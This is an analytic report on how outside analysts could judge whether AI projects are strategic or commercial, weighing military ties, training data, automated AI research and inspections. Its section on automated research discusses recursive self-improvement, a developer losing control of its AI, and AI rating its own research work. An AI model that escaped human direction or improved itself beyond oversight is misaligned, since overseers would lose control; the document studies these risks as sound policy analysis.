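### Rating

Military ties are a weak sign of strategic intent. If 90 per cent of strategic projects and 70 per cent of comparable commercial ones had a tie that outsiders could see, the likelihood ratio would be about 1.3, and a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent would rise to only 2.6 per cent. Long-term secondment of serving officers to research posts is moderate evidence. With a likelihood ratio of 5, it would raise the same 2 per cent chance to about 9 per cent. Documents that showed military control of the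 budget and priorities would be strong evidence, and might settle the question on their own. A lack of publications is weak evidence in general AI research and perhaps moderate evidence in a narrow military field.

A project can easily hide a few people by keeping officers off its website, paying them through another organisation, or leaving the military adaptation of a model to a separate unit. Hiding hundreds of researchers is harder because they have former colleagues, published work and careers that depend on being known. A project that forbids them to publish or travel will also find it harder to recruit. Hiding staff is therefore moderately hard for a large project that needs well-known scientists, and easier for one that trains its own graduates.

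Military ties are easy to fake, since any company can invite a retired general onto its board. A commercial company that wanted to look harmless could turn down defence work, and would lose little revenue if it had plenty of other customers, but it would have less choice if its own government insisted.

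## Evidence from training data

Training data could reveal a project's purpose better than its chips do. An owner can switch a chip from a chatbot to a sonar model in seconds, but a model that recognises submarines by their sound has to learn from recordings of submarines. No quantity of ordinary web pages can replace those recordings, and few companies have any use for them. Radar returns, classified intelligence reports and weapons telemetry (the measurements a missile sends back in flight) also have few civilian buyers.

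How much the data reveal depends on when the project uses them. Developers of large language models first train them on huge amounts of general text and computer code. An army and a bank would want much the same material, so an analyst learns almost nothing about purpose from it. Later, the developer or anyone else with a copy of the model can specialise it with a much smaller set of examples chosen for a particular job. Test data can reveal even more. To test whether a model can tell a tank from a tractor, somebody has to collect and label pictures of both, and those pictures show fairly directly what the owners want the model to do. The most revealing sets also tend to be the smallest, which makes the analyst's work harder.

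### How outsiders learn about data

There are five main ways to find out what a project trains on. The last column of the table is an editorial judgement.

| Source | What it can show | Would it exist for a secret project? |
|---|---|---|
| Tenders and purchase notices | What data or tools a buyer wants | Rarely, since the buyer can use classified tenders |
| Labelling contracts | Who marks up the examples, and what they show | Perhaps, but the project can use its own cleared staff |
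| Published papers | The method, the original model, sometimes the size of the dataset | Rarely, since the sponsor can forbid publication |
| Behaviour of a released model | Knowledge that is hard to get from public sources | No, unless the project releases a model |
| Theft, or a source inside | The data or the model itself | Yes |

Even open contracts can be slow to become public. The US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency awarded a large data-labelling contract in September 2025, but the winner confirmed it only in November, after a government shutdown, according to Washington Technology's *Enabled Intelligence books $708M data labeling contract* (2025).

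Published papers are plentiful but often too general to identify a project's data. CSET studied the obstacles to military AI using 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers worried that their army was behind the American one. An analyst can learn a lot about Chinese military thinking from such articles without learning what any one data centre is doing.

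A released model's behaviour is ambiguous evidence of what its developer intended to train it on. If the model correctly described an unpublished radar, its developer might have deliberately trained it on secret files, or someone might have leaked the files onto the web years earlier, where the developer collected them along with other pages. If the project is secret, only theft or an inside source is likely to reveal its training data, and anyone with that access would find the project's plans better evidence of its intent than the data.

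### Requests from the Chinese army

The richest public evidence about military data comes from China's People's Liberation Army (PLA). *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Some leave little doubt about their purpose, such as those for software to identify underwater targets from sonar data and to improve torpedo homing. Another request was for a searchable library of fake video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages. A request for a deepfake detector specified three datasets for testing it.

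Probasco and colleagues think the army was so explicit because it wanted bids from companies outside the traditional defence industry. Most of the budgets were small and the deadlines short, often three to six months, which suggests the projects were experiments. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, but their collection excludes classified tenders, where the most sensitive data would probably appear. The requests are no longer online, and the researchers do not cite individual documents, so outsiders cannot easily check their interpretation. They have since analysed three years of requests for a Foreign Affairs article, which The Decoder summarised.

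A request shows what the army wanted, but the army may not have bought it. CSET found fewer than a third as many award notices as requests from the same two years, so many requests may have led to no purchase, or to one the army did not announce.

The requests are also less useful for judging purpose than they appear, because nobody doubted that the PLA had military aims. Many of them concern water temperature, salinity and background noise in the ocean, which sonar operators, fishing fleets and weather forecasters all need to know. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult or impossible to tell what a particular maritime request is for, and they assume a military or security use because the PLA made it. That assumption is reasonable, but it rests on the buyer's identity rather than the data. An analyst who counted both a supplier's contract with the PLA and the ocean data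 it supplied would therefore be counting the same evidence twice.

Translation can create false alarms too. Several requests use the Chinese term *mubiao jiance*, which Probasco and colleagues translate as "target detection" but which may only mean detecting objects. A Chinese company that makes software for self-driving cars would use the same term for detecting pedestrians.

### Military versions of open models

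A military user can get a specialised model without training one from scratch. In November 2024, Reuters reported on a paper in which Chinese researchers, some from the PLA's Academy of Military Science, adapted an early version of Llama, the language model whose weights Meta publishes, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. They used about 100,000 records of military dialogue. If each record contained 500 tokens, the whole set would fit easily on a memory stick and contain 50 million tokens, about 0.005 per cent of the trillion or more Meta used to train the original.

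The researchers did not say whether the army was using ChatBIT, and Meta said it had not authorised any military use in China. A few days after the report, the American company Scale AI announced Defense Llama, which Intelligence Community News describes as built on Meta's Llama 3. Researchers serving two rival armed forces had therefore started from the same family of models. No one could have predicted from Meta's original training data which army would use the result. The military data were evidence about the people who added them, as with the Chinese military tools built on DeepSeek's models.

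### Training on classified material

A language model can answer a question about a classified report that the user supplies without any change to its weights. Training on the report does change the weights, so the model may later reveal secrets from it to someone who has never seen it.

American armed forces already use commercial models in the first way, and the Pentagon has discussed the second. In March 2026, The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data* relayed an MIT Technology Review report that cited a US defence official. Under the reported plan, companies such as OpenAI or xAI would train a copy of a model on classified data in an accredited data centre. The Pentagon would own the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon planned to try the method first on unclassified data, such as commercial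 satellite images. Engadget's *Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data* gives a similar account but relies on the same report, so it is not independent confirmation.

Since then, companies have begun to offer the necessary facilities. ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos, CoreWeave Partner on Secure AI for National Security Missions* reports that the two companies are offering classified cloud services that include training and fine-tuning models. Capacity may still be limited. In May, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the shortage of top chips was especially acute for the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, which had not set aside enough money for suitable facilities.

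Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified AI work from Anthropic's models to other companies' models. Her account is about using models, not training them on secrets. The public evidence therefore establishes a plan, facilities for sale and widespread use, but it does not establish that any company has trained a large language model on classified data.

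A military product name is not proof of strategic intent either. At the end of August, the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government to its GenAI.mil platform. ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* reports that both are approved to handle sensitive but unclassified information, and that their uses include logistics and paperwork.

If the plan goes ahead, analysts in Beijing could find that several American companies had trained models on battlefield reports, and could fairly conclude that the Pentagon wanted military models. But each company would still have its original model and civilian customers, so the finding would show only that the company was a mixed project, which its defence contracts had already suggested.

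### Wuhan

In the Chinese city of Wuhan, one source of data could serve economic, political and strategic aims at once. *Wuhan's AI Development*, a CSET report (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), describes two state-backed efforts there. In May 2021, the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone announced a platform to bring AI into the city's industry, science and commerce. In November 2022, a group led by Peking University set up an institute to build a "large-scale social simulator", a virtual society of millions of people based on data about individuals, groups and public services. The institute's chief scientist is Zhu Songchun, the director of BIGAI.

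The developers think an AI system will learn more from the life of a real city than from a fixed collection of web pages, and that this could lead to artificial general intelligence. They would use the system to run the city, and the system would improve by doing so.

The economic aim is plausible, since Wuhan's AI computing centre was reportedly serving 300 companies by September 2024. Political control is also an explicit aim. Zhu has said the simulator will provide early warnings for "social governance" and monitor the movement of people, and researchers at Tsinghua University studied the spread of inflammatory messages in a paper on a related simulator. The case for a strategic aim depends on the national goal of leading in general AI, and on a supercomputing centre next door that works mainly for high-technology fields such as aerospace, gene sequencing and national defence.

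All three aims require data on how factories run, what people buy and where they go. A delivery company would want much of the same data, so the data's likelihood ratio is close to 1, even though the project's sponsors openly discuss their goals. Political control also doesn't fit neatly under either strategic or commercial intent. A government that watches its own citizens is pursuing a state aim, but not necessarily an advantage over other states.

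Hannas and colleagues draw heavily on official notices, Chinese newspapers and the institutes' own websites, whose writers had reasons to make the project sound impressive. The developers hope the project will contribute to general AI, but nobody has shown that it does. The AI computing centre was modest, with a capacity of 400 petaflops in September 2024, equal to about 400 H100 chips if officials counted in the usual 16-bit format. The supercomputing centre's defence work is weak evidence about the simulator, because the two may have little in common beyond being on the same street. Better evidence would be what the developers test the simulator on and which ministries receive the results.

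Zhu first presented version 1.0 of the simulator in October 2024. In May 2025, Hannas and colleagues expected Beijing to extend the system to other cities if it showed promise. A wider rollout would give the developers more data of the same ambiguous kind.

### Fields with many civilian buyers

Governments were once the main users of satellite images, but insurers, commodity traders and researchers who count data-centre cooling fans now buy them too. Even the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) buys commercial images. NGA's *Contract Announcements* lists a five-year contract, worth about $359 million, for access to images from the satellite company Maxar.

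The labels on training images can reveal more about a project's intent than the images themselves. The same photograph could be labelled to identify wheat in a field or a missile launcher at its edge. In September 2024, the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency invited bids for labelling work worth up to $708 million over as long as seven years, partly to support Maven, the Pentagon's programme for analysing images with AI (NGA 2024). Breaking Defense reports that the labels will be used to train models to find targets of interest. This is clear evidence of the agency's intent, but Enabled Intelligence, the start-up that won the contract, may only want the money, which would make its own intent commercial.

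Computer security is harder to judge because attackers and defenders study the same flaws. The PLA asked for tools to find hidden ways into software, which any bank would want too. A request about testing encryption was more suggestive because it mentioned what was probably MISTY1, a cipher that the Japanese government used from 2003 to 2013. Probasco and colleagues suspect that the PLA may want to read old intercepted messages, though the same tests could help it protect its own networks. A project may not need unusual data, since general models trained to write software have already become good enough at hacking for the American government to ask for limits on their release.

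The PLA requested a language-model system to detect early signs of infectious disease online, and an algorithm to monitor pathogens. Neither request implies a weapons programme, because an army needs to protect its soldiers from disease and so has the same reason as a health ministry to look for signs of an epidemic. Drug companies also train models on genetic data, including data from dangerous microbes, to develop vaccines. The Office of Technology Assessment warned in 1993 that vaccine research is hard to tell from weapons research, and the warning still applies.

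### Rating

Training on specialised military data could be a strong sign of strategic intent, but in practice it is only a moderate one because outsiders seldom see the data. Suppose 60 per cent of strategic projects train on such data and only 3 per cent of comparable commercial ones do. An observer who could inspect every project's files would have a likelihood ratio of 20. But suppose outsiders learn of only a tenth of the strategic cases and half of the commercial ones, which often involve public contracts. They will then see the sign in 6 per cent of strategic projects and 1.5 per cent of commercial ones, which reduces the ratio to 4. Seeing the sign would raise a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent to about 7.5 per cent, and not seeing it would lower the chance only to about 1.9 per cent.

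These percentages are guesses, and the Pentagon's plan could change them. If 30 per cent of commercial developers trained military versions of their models, and outsiders still learned of half of these cases, the sign would be visible in 15 per cent of commercial projects. The ratio would then be 0.4, so openly reported military data would slightly favour a commercial explanation. Data from fields with many civilian uses, such as satellite imagery and biology, are a weak sign unless the labels or tests point to a military task.

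A project can easily hide its data by keeping a small dataset on its own machines and leaving the military specialisation to a separate unit elsewhere. Hiding it may be moderately hard if the project needs thousands of outside workers to label images, or new ships and sensors to collect recordings, but most large armed forces already own plenty of sensors. A company can also easily create a false sign by publishing a paper on sonar without changing its main business, although it would have little reason to invite suspicion of strategic intent.

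## Evidence from automated AI research

MAIM's three proposers fear automated AI research more than the other five signs. But leading commercial developers already partly automate their AI research and publish figures on their progress.

### How the loop works

Developers improve their models through a repeated cycle, and AI systems can take over some or all of each step:

1. A researcher or an AI system proposes a change, such as a new way to train a model or select its data.
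2. One of them writes the code, along with tests to show whether the change helps.
3. The experiment runs on a group of chips, usually at a small scale first, while a person or another AI system watches for faults.
4. They compare the results with the existing method and decide whether to drop the idea, test it at a larger scale or adopt it.
5. The developer builds the successful changes into the next large training run, and the new model helps with the next round.

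If each new model is a better researcher than the last, each round can go faster than the one before. How much faster depends on the slowest step. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that when Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to produce more code, the work slowed down at the point where people had to review it. Engineers call this Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

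Overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p / s)

Suppose writing code takes up half the time in a research project and AI makes it ten times as fast. The whole project then goes about 1.8 times as fast, and even instant coding would only double the pace. A much larger gain would require AI to take over planning and judgement too, and experiments to finish sooner.

### Why rivals might sabotage it

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) illustrate an intelligence recursion, the version of the loop that runs without people. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI system working day and night, each doing world-class research at 100 times human speed, which would be equivalent to a million researchers. They argue that even if overall progress became only ten times as fast, a decade of AI development would fit into a year.

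Hendrycks and colleagues think automating AI research would provoke sabotage because a rival state would be in danger whether or not the developer kept control of its AI. Every country would be at risk if the developer lost control, and its government might gain weapons that no other state could counter if it didn't. They add that leaders who find losing the race unacceptable might accept a 10 per cent or higher chance of losing control, and other countries would share that risk without having agreed to it.

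The rival might also have little time. Suppose two countries progress at the same pace until one becomes r times as fast and the other cannot copy its results. The faster country's lead, counted in months of progress at the old pace, then grows by r − 1 months every month. It would gain an extra year's lead in a year at twice the old pace, or in about six weeks at ten times the old pace. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks American models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A tenfold speedup could double such a lead in three to six weeks.

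Nobody knows whether a recursion would be that fast. Much depends on whether a million artificial researchers would have enough chips for their experiments. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, notes that studies disagree about how much a shortage of chips would slow the research.

### What the companies report

In September 2026, Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works without people. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More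 than 90 per cent of the work was at AL3 or above, but no area Anthropic measured had reached AL5.

"Leads" therefore overstates the AI's role, since a person still assigns and oversees the work. Anthropic also made the ratings itself, using its own models to assess Slack messages and other internal records. Business Today reports that the company acknowledged the lack of a standard method and the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent is too large for moderate errors to erase, but the 26 per cent figure is a rough estimate.

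OpenAI made a similar announcement the same month in *Research acceleration* (2026). It claims to have reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028. By mid-August, its agents were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour in the research organisation, though this running time may include a lot of wasted effort. Over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up a tiny share of the agents' output.

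Google has been less specific, but Freedom Bunker quotes Google employee Logan Kilpatrick as saying in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement". Recursive self-improvement is the industry's usual term for AI that improves itself with little or no human help. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* describes Anthropic as one of several companies focusing on it. The neolab Discovery Loop is also built around this idea.

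### Whether progress has doubled

A company can hand over a lot of work to AI without improving its models much faster. Anthropic's safety policy therefore sets a threshold at a doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. In August, Anthropic said in its public risk report that it had found no such doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below a twofold speedup and the company considered a higher figure plausible.

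Later evidence has superseded that finding. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff. It concluded in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR thought the rate could be from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace.

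The main evidence is METR's estimate that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. Luisa Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, writes that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted.

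The doubling warrants caution because the benchmarks cover tasks that are easy to check, and progress may have been unusually slow in the earlier period. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement. Anthropic's staff said in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, but METR gave these answers very little weight. In May, METR had criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the framing of its questions. Even if the staff were right, the company's overall progress could speed up much less than its individual researchers' work, because of Amdahl's law.

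On 10 November, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall progress and its expectations for future models, rather than on observations of current ones. The technical document for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, was dated a day earlier and said that the model had probably not met the threshold. METR, in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), thought that Anthropic's July models might plausibly have crossed it already.

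Anthropic's progress has probably accelerated a lot, mainly because of AI, but even people with access to the data are uncertain how much. A foreign government that planned to act when a rival's pace doubled therefore could not expect to know when that had happened. The acceleration is not yet an intelligence recursion, because people still direct the research.

### Danger and purpose are different questions

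An analyst who treated automated AI research as a sign of strategic intent would misjudge both Anthropic and BIGAI, the state institute in Beijing. Anthropic has thousands of paying customers and has fought the Pentagon in court, yet it is one of the companies closest to the automated AI research that MAIM is meant to deter. BIGAI is probably strategic, but its published approach does not rely on automated AI research.

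An intelligence service therefore has to decide which question it is answering. Evidence of automated research barely helps if a president asks whether a foreign company is working for its government, but it may be the most important evidence the service has if the president asks whether the company could soon give its country a lead that others cannot close. Calling the project "commercial" could wrongly reassure a reader who meant the second question, while warning of a "recursion" could suggest a hostile plan when companies are only competing with each other.

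Purpose still affects which response is likely to work. A company that needs customers and investors will usually obey its own country's laws, so a rival government might achieve more by negotiating over those laws than by sabotage. On 30 November, Amodei called on Congress to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before a new frontier model can help build its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself, with an exemption for safety work, and has delayed the main training of its next model from November to January.

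A state project racing for dominance would have little reason to ask for such a law. But asking takes little effort, and foreign governments cannot easily check whether the delay is real. The proposal may also have a purpose besides safety. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, objects that rules written for companies with large legal teams would protect those companies from new competitors. If he is right, the proposal is less admirable, but a commercial motive is more plausible.

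### What outsiders can see

Computing that serves no customers is one possible sign of automated research. But laboratories already use many of their chips for experiments, and the AI agents themselves may add little to the total. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents at work at any one time in August. If each produces 50 tokens a second without a break, and each chip handles 0.8 million tokens an hour, as ChinaTalk assumed for business use, the agents would need about 6,750 H100 chips, or roughly 12 megawatts of IT power. Even if Anthropic's most advanced models need ten times as much computing per token, the agents would use only about an eighth of a one-gigawatt campus. The agents' experiments could use far more, but from outside they would look like ordinary training.

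Even a large change in the most sensitive work may not alter a site's total electricity use. In August, OpenAI restricted work on its GPT-6 Astra models because of their possible hacking abilities. During the following week, the computing it allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on these models fell by 59 per cent. Researchers moved to other models, and this shift made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. These figures cover only part of OpenAI's computing, but they suggest that a foreign intelligence service watching its electricity use could have missed the restriction.

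Hiring is hard to interpret too. A company that automated its research might advertise fewer jobs for junior engineers, but so might one that was short of money. Automation could also lead a company to hire more people, because each researcher who can direct a team of agents becomes more valuable. Analysts would learn more from a long period in which a company recruited very few researchers but kept releasing much better models. They would still have to rule out contractors, acquisitions and staff at other sites as explanations.

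Unexplained jumps in released models seem more promising, since anyone can test those models. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures by April. It attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. People could have made that improvement in method without automated research. When Anthropic's Claude Mythos seemed to jump ahead, Benjamin Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* cautioned that it was a single case and might reflect an unusually large increase in training compute.

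Observers who see only released models can also miss an acceleration. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that Mythos was a single step up and that the pace had otherwise not changed. The faster trend became clear only when internal models were included. The Indian Express reports that Anthropic finished training three of these between July and October. A foreign service that relied on public releases would have been months behind, even if no one had tried to deceive it.

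Companies are the best source for now. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI speeds up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #196* that OpenAI recently published figures on how its models' perplexity has improved over time. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. OpenAI proposed that other companies publish their figures too, to track the pace of development.

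Such disclosures are voluntary, and companies have reasons to limit them. *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions in METR's report. He wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster. A secret state programme would have the same two reasons for silence, so a refusal to explain a sudden improvement is weak evidence of whether a project's purpose is strategic or commercial.

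### How much computing the research needs

A state might also do some of this research at a site too small to notice. In 2025, Peter Barnett examined the algorithmic innovations behind two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher reports Barnett's finding that developers had produced about half of these innovations with less than eight H100 equivalents of computing capacity. About half also took less than roughly 10²¹ calculations in total. Eight H100 chips fit in one server, and at 40 per cent of their maximum speed they could do that many calculations in under four days. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of this size.

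A hidden server might still be unable to keep up with Anthropic. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so developers have to test the promising ones again on far more chips. Scher also cites a finding by Gundlach and colleagues that the benefits of several of the most important innovations depend on the scale of training. A secret team with eight chips might therefore find a good idea but be unable to confirm that it works at a larger scale.

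Barnett's sample is also a limited guide to automated research. It covers publicly described methods from two models, and companies may keep their most valuable methods secret. The figures include the computing used to run experiments but not the computing an AI system would need to devise them. Running a large team of advanced AI researchers would itself take thousands of chips. A state could make its project less visible by using smaller models, or by doing early experiments in an ordinary office and large tests in a commercial data centre.

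### Rating

Heavy use of automated AI research is weak evidence of whether a project's intent is strategic or commercial. If 70 per cent of strategic projects and 80 per cent of comparable commercial ones used it heavily, the likelihood ratio would be about 0.9, and observing heavy use would lower a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent to about 1.8 per cent. These shares are guesses.

Urgency has a different scale because it measures how soon a rival government might have to respond, whatever the project's purpose. In the table, low urgency means the government probably has years, medium means about a year, and high means months or weeks. These are editorial judgements.

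| Stage of automation | Position in late 2026 | Sign of strategic purpose | Urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does parts of tasks under close direction | Routine at Anthropic and OpenAI | Weak | Low |
| AI leads many tasks while people supervise | About a quarter of Anthropic's measured work in August | Weak | Medium |
| AI runs the whole loop without people | No leading company claims to have reached it | Weak | High |

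The rating for purpose could change if governments restricted the last stage, which Amodei already calls "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company. If companies obeyed such a law and the commercial share fell from 80 to 10 per cent, while 70 per cent of strategic projects carried on, the ratio of the strategic share to the commercial share would rise to 7. The law would then help foreign analysts judge purpose, as long as they could find the projects that ignored it.

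Anthropic's policy calls for better protection against theft as the company approaches the policy's threshold for automated AI research, so an analyst should not count automated research and stronger security as independent evidence.

A company can easily exaggerate how much of its research it has automated, because the published figures come mostly from its own records. A state project can easily hide automated research by running it on machines it already uses for training and keeping the resulting models to itself. A commercial developer would lose sales if it withheld its best models for long. Either kind of project could soon fall behind its rivals if it gave up automated research.

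## Insiders, inspections and the combining of signs

The people who run a project decide its purpose in budget meetings, contracts and arguments over who gets the chips, none of which satellites can photograph. An analyst with a source in the meetings, or with copies of the documents, has much less need to infer the owners' aims from visible signs such as fences and cooling fans.

### What insiders and documents can show

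The most useful documents would show paying customers waiting for chips while a ministry's training run goes ahead free of charge. Budgets can show the same preference over a longer period, especially when they identify who has agreed to cover the losses if the product fails.

A plan, even a genuine one, is weaker evidence than a budget. Officials who want money exaggerate, as Zhu Songchun may have done when he compared his institute to a bomb programme. A ministry might also plan to take over a private data centre in wartime, but that would show the ministry's intentions, not the owner's.

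Human sources can lie, misunderstand what they see or repeat gossip. The value of their reports depends heavily on how often someone would make the same claim about a commercial project. Take the example of 4 strategic projects among 200, and suppose that for 60 per cent of strategic projects and 3 per cent of commercial ones, an insider would tell an intelligence service that a ministry directs the work. The likelihood ratio is 20, and such a report raises the chance of strategic intent from 2 to about 29 per cent. If false reports from swindlers and resentful former employees raise the rate for commercial projects to 12 per cent, the ratio falls to 5 and the chance to about 9 per cent.

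Companies know that outsiders want this kind of evidence. *Trump Admin, US Businesses ‘Need To Be Wary’ Of AI Espionage* (Frudd, 2026) reports an allegation that an OpenAI engineer hid a recording device in an office where staff discussed government work, product plans and strategy. Such recordings would reveal more about a project's purpose than satellite images would.

### Methods designed to police an agreement

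Most research on getting inside evidence about AI projects comes from people who want governments to agree limits on AI and check that everyone keeps to them. An early example, *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024), describes ten methods and groups them by how much cooperation they need. A government could use five without the other side's consent: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Another three are inspections of data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The last two need chips that report where they are or how their owners use them.

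In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Scher and Thiergart (2024) found that most technical verification methods needed years of further research. They argued that on-site inspectors could often do the same job in the meantime. They expected whistleblower programmes and interviews to work for a wide range of claims, and they preferred tracking chips from the factory onwards over searching for secret data centres.

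*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six layers of checks. Three rely on equipment: security features inside AI chips, taps on the connections between them, and sensors such as power meters. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence services. Baker and colleagues think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance on its own. They treat satellite images and published information only as supplements, because a determined state could evade both.

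Scher's 2026 paper on restricting AI research has the longest list, with 28 measures. Eight deal with covert projects, and he ranks them informally by their costs and benefits. Whistleblowers come first, followed by intelligence gathering, interviews, and international search warrants and inspections. Polygraphs are near the bottom because scientists have not established that they are reliable. Scher concludes that whistleblowers and intelligence gathering would probably be the best ways to find a covert project, and that secret data centres are the hardest problem. AI research is harder to detect than most weapons work because its only conspicuous physical inputs are chips and data centres. But researchers need to record their ideas and experiments, so they often leave a paper trail.

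All four works describe human sources as valuable, and the later ones rely on them more than on satellites. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from four independent works, because Scher wrote or co-wrote two of them, and Wasil and colleagues credit Baker with the idea of regular interviews. All four also draw on precedents from other fields and on expert judgement, since no government has yet tried these methods under an AI agreement.

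Human sources are promising because large groups find it hard to keep secrets. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If each of n people has an independent chance p of revealing a secret in a given year, the chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With 287 people and an invented p of 0.5 per cent, that chance is about 76 per cent.

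Far fewer people may know a project's purpose than know how its models work. An engineer can spend a year improving a general model, believing it is for a consumer app. If only 15 people know that a ministry will get the best version, the chance of a leak in a year falls to about 7 per cent, and the sponsor has probably chosen those 15 for their loyalty. Automated research will reduce the number of engineers who could leak information, though Baker and colleagues expect some leaders and data-centre staff to remain human.

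These methods are also meant to show whether someone has broken a rule, whereas the analyst wants to know what a project is for. Monitoring equipment might prove that a training run exceeded an agreed limit without revealing whether a bank or an army wanted the result. Whistleblowing may also be less useful here. Scher's model is the American securities regulator's programme, which pays informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. A lawful defence contract produces no penalty to share, and an employee who approves of the contract has no reason to report it.

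Interviews and financial records are more useful for judging purpose. An inspector can ask several people separately who chose the last training run, who paid for it and who could have refused it, then compare their answers with the accounts. But nobody has to answer unless their government has agreed to the inspection. Even a right to inspect may go unused. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member can request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but Scher notes that no country has ever done so.

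### Why a harmless project might refuse

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) shows why even an honest party might resist inspection. Its example is a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China to declare their largest training runs in advance. To check that a run stayed below a limit, a monitor might need to know how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The same information could reveal how fast the country can mobilise its computing, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national security work.

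Better analysis could make the problem worse. An analyst might work out how often a laboratory runs experiments by comparing a series of summary reports, each harmless on its own, with power use, hiring and satellite images. The laboratory must also consider what future AI systems could extract from reports that its rivals store today. If it supplies less data as a result, the monitor will have more doubts and ask for more access, which makes the laboratory more afraid of spying. Politicians who oppose the agreement can then use the remaining doubts to demand stricter checks.

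Daley's historical example is the failed attempt in 1963 to ban all nuclear tests. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, and inspectors sent to find out might also spy. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered three inspections a year, while the United States wanted seven. Each number came from a political choice about how much doubt the government could accept, not from seismology. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

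Evidence of purpose is even more sensitive than evidence about a training run. To prove that its purpose is mainly commercial, a company might have to show contracts, prices, customer lists and plans that its competitors could use. If 90 per cent of strategic projects and 80 per cent of commercial ones refused to show these, refusal would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.1 in favour of strategic intent.

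The ratio could improve if inspectors learned less, because more commercial projects might then cooperate. Daley wants monitoring systems to have "filterability", meaning that they separate the answer about compliance from everything else and let the inspected side check what the monitors collected and kept. If only 20 per cent of commercial projects still refused such inspections, refusal would have a ratio of 4.5 and would raise a 2 per cent chance of strategic intent to about 8 per cent. Daley admits that nobody knows whether such a system could withstand a hostile state.

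A country may have another innocent reason to refuse inspections. Daley points out that a country with a large lead may not want to warn its rivals if it thinks the lead will be decisive. Even then, the leading project might be a company that got ahead by selling products.

### Adding signs together

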